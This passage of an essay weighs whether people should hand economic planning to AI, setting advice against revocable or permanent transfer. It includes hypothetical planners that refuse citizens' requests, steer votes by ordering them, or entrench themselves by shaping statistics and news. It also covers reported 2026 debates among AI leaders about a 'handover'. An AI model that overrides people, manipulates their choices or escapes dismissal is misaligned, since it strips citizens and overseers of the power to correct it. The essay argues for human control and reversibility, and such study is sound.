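The premise about benefit also assumes that the AI would use its judgement for people's good, which developers can't yet guarantee. It further assumes that making their own choices doesn't itself make people's lives better. A woman who opens a bakery against good advice and barely breaks even may prefer that life to a richer one that a planner chose for her. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly wrote in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* that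 people would simply prefer to do some things themselves, even if AI did them better.

A good planner could allow for this by leaving the baker alone. Doing the same is harder for choices that a whole country makes together, because the citizens and the planner can't both have the final say.

### When better judgement justifies authority

A financial adviser who would manage your money better than you do has no right to take over your bank account. Amodei's post applies this kind of reasoning to government. He thinks society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, even if autocracy did make better and faster decisions than democracy, as its defenders have claimed for thousands of years. He doubts that claim, and says his argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

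Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, writes in *These Parchment Barriers* that no amount of scientific discovery, technological progress or economic growth would be worth the loss of long-run individual autonomy that he fears.

"No amount" is hard to defend. If a planner could prevent a million children's deaths a year, those children would have a strong interest in a handover and no vote on it. We also accept that expertise justifies some authority. Passengers can't outvote a pilot during a landing, for example. But a pilot's authority covers one flight, and an airline can dismiss her afterwards. A lot depends on which kind of authority the AI would get:

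| Arrangement | What the AI does | What people can do about a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Predicts what each set of weights would lead to | Choose other weights |
| Revocable delegation | Chooses the weights for now | Take the decision back |
| Permanent transfer | Chooses the weights for good | Nothing |

Advice and revocable delegation would provide much of the benefit. If an AI knew how to prevent those deaths, it could tell us, and most governments would probably listen. Permanent transfer helps only where people would reject good advice or wrongly take a decision back. Governments do sometimes reject good advice, as South Africa's did in the early 2000s when it delayed providing HIV drugs. Researchers later estimated that the delay caused more than 300,000 deaths. The case for a permanent transfer depends on how common such mistakes would be, and on whether the planner would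 make worse ones.

### A planner that nobody can overrule

Suppose a permanent transfer works as well as its supporters hope. A planner takes over a country's economy, and every year people are healthier, richer and happier than they would otherwise have been. It grants most requests but refuses those it expects people to regret, and no vote, court or strike can change its decisions. The residents of Mill Street ask for their bakery back. The planner refuses because it predicts, correctly, that they would shop there for a month and then return to the cheaper bread it already delivers.

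The residents of Mill Street are getting a good deal, but they can't set the goal, because the planner can refuse. They are therefore not in control as Chin and colleagues use the term, though control in this sense doesn't require direct command of AI systems. A planner that nobody could switch off could still leave people in control of what they care about if it always adopted the public's latest goals.

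Someone who thinks only wellbeing matters would say that nothing is missing, since the residents are better off by assumption. The philosopher Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition disagree, because they hold that a person who lives at another's mercy is unfree, however kind the other is. On this view, the residents are unfree even when the planner grants their requests.

Respekt's *Co získáme a o co přijdeme, když se dobrovolně vzdáme kontroly* describes a similar bargain. Americans could press a red button that would make China the first hyperpower and leave them with only a vague idea of what was happening there. In return they would get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever, but they could never regain control. Fakti.bg's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer* attributes this kind of trade-off to Ezra Klein of The New York Times.

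Refusing to press the button might show only that Americans distrust China. The imaginary planner avoids this problem because we assume it is reliable, but nobody facing the real choice could assume that. They would know only that its results had been good so far. Some of people's discomfort with the planner may be ordinary caution, which is hard to set aside for a thought experiment.

Even a unanimous vote for the planner would leave out everyone not yet born, and a permanent planner would take away their ability to choose. Constitutions also bind later generations, but Germany's protects that ability by forbidding any amendment that would abolish democracy.

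### Purchases, votes, needs and second thoughts

If people keep the choice of ends, they still need a way to turn what they want into weights. One way is to use what they buy. McAllester, whose objective weights consumption by price, compares purchases to votes on what to produce. If one family has $910 to spend and nine others have $10 each, the first family has 91 per cent of the votes. If all ten had $100, the other nine would have 90 per cent.

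McAllester notes that poor people's needs are more pressing and perhaps deserve extra weight, and that health also affects how much a purchase matters. Equal incomes would not solve the health problem, because a family that has to buy insulin has less money left to influence what else is produced. Purchases are also a poor measure of how much people want clean air or a lively street, which nobody can buy alone.

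Democratic planning gives everyone an equal vote, but it has to combine conflicting wishes into one objective. Suppose five voters choose the weight on chips, with bread fixed at 4, and want 4, 5, 6, 9 and 11. The average is 7, so the economy makes both goods. If the voter who wants 9 claims to want 30, the average rises to 11.2, which is above the switching point of 8, and the economy stops making bread. Using the middle value, 6, would prevent this, because that voter can't change it by exaggerating.

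With three options, a majority may not have a consistent ranking at all. Suppose three regions of equal size rank bread, chips and clinics:

| Region | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Bread | Chips | Clinics |
| Coast | Chips | Clinics | Bread |
| South | Clinics | Bread | Chips |

If two regions out of three prefer bread to chips, two prefer chips to clinics, and two prefer clinics to bread, no objective function can match all three majorities, because it would have to score each option above itself. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single voter always gets her way.

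In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that AI could help citizens by gathering their opinions and finding common ground. Suppose most voters prefer bread to chips, clinics to bread, and chips to clinics, and an AI only arranges the votes, two options at a time, with the first winner facing the remaining option. Clinics win if the first vote is between bread and chips, bread wins if it is between chips and clinics, and chips win if it is between clinics and bread. An AI that knew the rankings could choose the result by choosing the order, which would give it authority even if it was meant only to advise.

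Post-growth economists criticise economic growth as a goal for rich countries and would start from people's needs instead. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI built in an economy that pursues endless growth would learn to pursue it too. They want the economy to aim for enough for everyone within planetary boundaries, the environmental limits within which people can live safely. They say humanity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries, while billions of people can't meet their essential needs.

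O'Neill and colleagues would replace optimising with "satisficing", which means stopping at a level that is good enough. If 30 batches of bread and 10 of chips were enough for the miniature economy, it would need 70 of its 100 units of energy and 50 of its 80 machine-hours. A maximising planner would use everything, and if better ovens saved energy, it would use the savings to make more. They propose caps on resources to prevent this "rebound".

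Satisficing also gives a planner less reason to take extreme measures, because its target is modest. But somebody has to decide what is enough, and that brings back the problem of conflicting wishes. O'Neill and colleagues also rely on the claim that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs, which other researchers dispute. They prefer AI that works as a tool and strengthens people's autonomy, so their proposals don't make a case for handing over the choice of ends.

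The last approach is to let an aligned AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called a version of this "coherent extrapolated volition". The approach is appealing because people often buy things they wish they didn't want. Amodei described something close to it, a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Mills reports that he added that this could be "derived from human values".

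People might reach different conclusions depending on what they learned first and whom they talked to, and a planner could dismiss any objection by claiming that people would agree if they understood. Predictions about what people would want if they knew more are easier to test when they are used as advice. An AI could predict that the residents of Mill Street would give up on the bakery once they had seen its costs, and then somebody could show them the costs and ask.

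### What AI leaders said in November 2026

The question became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) instead of fighting to keep control. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

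Mills contrasted this with recent statements by rival executives, who did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* also quotes Altman as saying that curing cancer in exchange for all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch".

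Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei opposes AI governing society but has mixed views on AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said that automating a task can save lives but may also eliminate jobs or speed up AI development too much. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it.

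Both accounts could be true. Amodei's denial concerns his own views and is little evidence of what his employees think, while the report doesn't establish how many of them want a handover. His earlier remark that people will want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI fits his distinction, since he was apparently talking about tasks. The economy he described, in which AI systems distribute resources, fits it less well, though he raised it only as a possibility.

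Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the Axios framing uncharitable, because anyone who uses a coding agent already lets AI make some decisions. But he thinks the companies' only good alternative to a handover is not building superintelligence. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control, and warns that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond control. It wants limits on how far AI can surpass people, though these limits could loosen as safeguards improve.

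These companies are competitors, and Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. OpenAI did take one costly step in September, when it paused training and evaluating its most capable models. Still, what the companies build will be better evidence of their views than their leaders' comments about one another.

### Is a national production target a task?

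Setting a nation's production targets could fall on either side of Amodei's line, depending on who decides how to weigh competing goals. If parliament has decided, computing the best plan is a task, however large. If the AI decides, it is governing, because it chooses which people go without when there isn't enough energy for both bread and chips. Unlike a bakery's customers, citizens can't avoid the result by shopping elsewhere.

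Many cases would lie in between. Suppose parliament asks for affordable bread in every town and leaves the details to AI. The AI then has to decide what price is affordable and how small a place can be and still count as a town. Choosing between 3,000 and 3,100 tonnes of flour is a detail, but leaving out every village with fewer than 500 people is a political decision. Parliament could keep such decisions for itself by requiring the AI to report any choice that makes an identifiable group worse off.

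The distinction works less well when many AI systems share the work. Running one firm looks like a task, but ten thousand AI managers each running one would together determine most of what a country produces, without anyone having voted to let AI govern. Ball warns in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views, that competition between companies could lead to this outcome.

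Amodei expects society, governments, companies and individual consumers each to make some of the decisions, and thinks there should be no single decision-maker, though his post doesn't offer a rule for such cases. This division of decisions would suit an economy where people already share them in this way, provided the government kept enough power to change the overall result.

### When control is not worth having

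Nyholm (2022) argues in *A new control problem?* that control is not always good in itself. Philosophers have long praised self-control, but it is wrong for one person to have complete control over another. Nyholm thinks control over AI may be good in itself if we can see it as a kind of self-control. If the AI is a person, or closely resembles one, complete control over it becomes troubling, at least because of what it symbolizes.

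Nyholm is mainly concerned with humanlike robots, and most production planners would be more like accounting software. He holds that control over pure tools is usually valuable only because it is useful. But his distinction also applies to the people in charge. If one minister or shareholder commanded an obedient planner, the economy would be under human control, but one person would control everyone else. Human control is therefore worth defending mostly when it means people governing themselves.

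Complete control may also be undesirable. Chin and colleagues cite Vacek (2023), who replies to Nyholm that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. A head teacher, for example, can set the curriculum and dismiss a bad teacher without scripting every lesson, and nobody considers the teacher a slave. People could likewise set an economy's ends and replace its planner without making every production decision.

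Nyholm divides control into several dimensions: whether a thing follows our wishes or values, whether we understand it, whether we can monitor it, how well we can intervene, and whether we can change or stop it. The planner that refused Mill Street its bakery might do well on the first three, since it follows people's deeper values, explains its decisions and publishes its figures. But people couldn't intervene in its decisions or change or stop it, and they would need to if it turned out to be wrong about their values.

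Ball defends human control on other grounds. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argues that humans should keep control of world events because they built civilisation. The article objects that he doesn't explain what makes human life valuable. Building something also doesn't usually entitle anyone to run it for ever, and many founders have lost control of their companies. A better reason for human control is that people have to live with the results, which would be true even if AI had built most of the economy.

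### Keeping a way back

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early argument for reversibility in 1960, in a passage that Nyholm quotes. He argued that if we use a machine we can't effectively interfere with, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really want. People have seldom had good reason to be that sure. A planner that based its goals on British purchases in 1780 would have valued sugar highly and given no weight to the enslaved people who grew it. If people had permanently handed it the choice of goals, abolitionists could not have changed those goals by persuading people that slavery was wrong.

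Reversibility has a cost, because people may dismiss a planner that is right. Suppose a planner with the right ends would make life better by 10 points a year for 50 years, and one with the wrong ends would make it worse. If people keep the power to dismiss it, they notice wrong ends after five years. They may also dismiss a good planner at the start and never try again. Keeping the power is worthwhile as long as the chance of that mistake stays below the figure in the last column:

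| Chance that the ends are right | Yearly loss if they are wrong | Highest acceptable chance of dismissing a good planner |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 points | 10% |
| 99% | 10 points | 0.9% |
| 99% | 100 points | 9% |

The second row offers the strongest case for a permanent transfer. If people were very sure of the planner's values and a mistake would do only moderate harm, their own bad judgement could be the greater danger. But it's difficult to see how anyone could justify 99 per cent confidence in those values without first watching the planner for a long time, and they would want the power to dismiss it while they watched. The example also understates the value of reversibility, because in reality people who dismissed a good planner could usually reappoint it.

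A power to dismiss the planner also has to work in practice. Microsoft's draft code requires its models to accept shutdown, but that doesn't help if nobody knows a shutdown is needed. If the planner produced all the economic statistics and wrote most of the news, voters might keep it forever because they read only good reports about it. They would need some independent measurements, such as surveys the planner didn't design. They could also make its authority expire every few years unless they voted to renew it, so that keeping the planner would require a decision.
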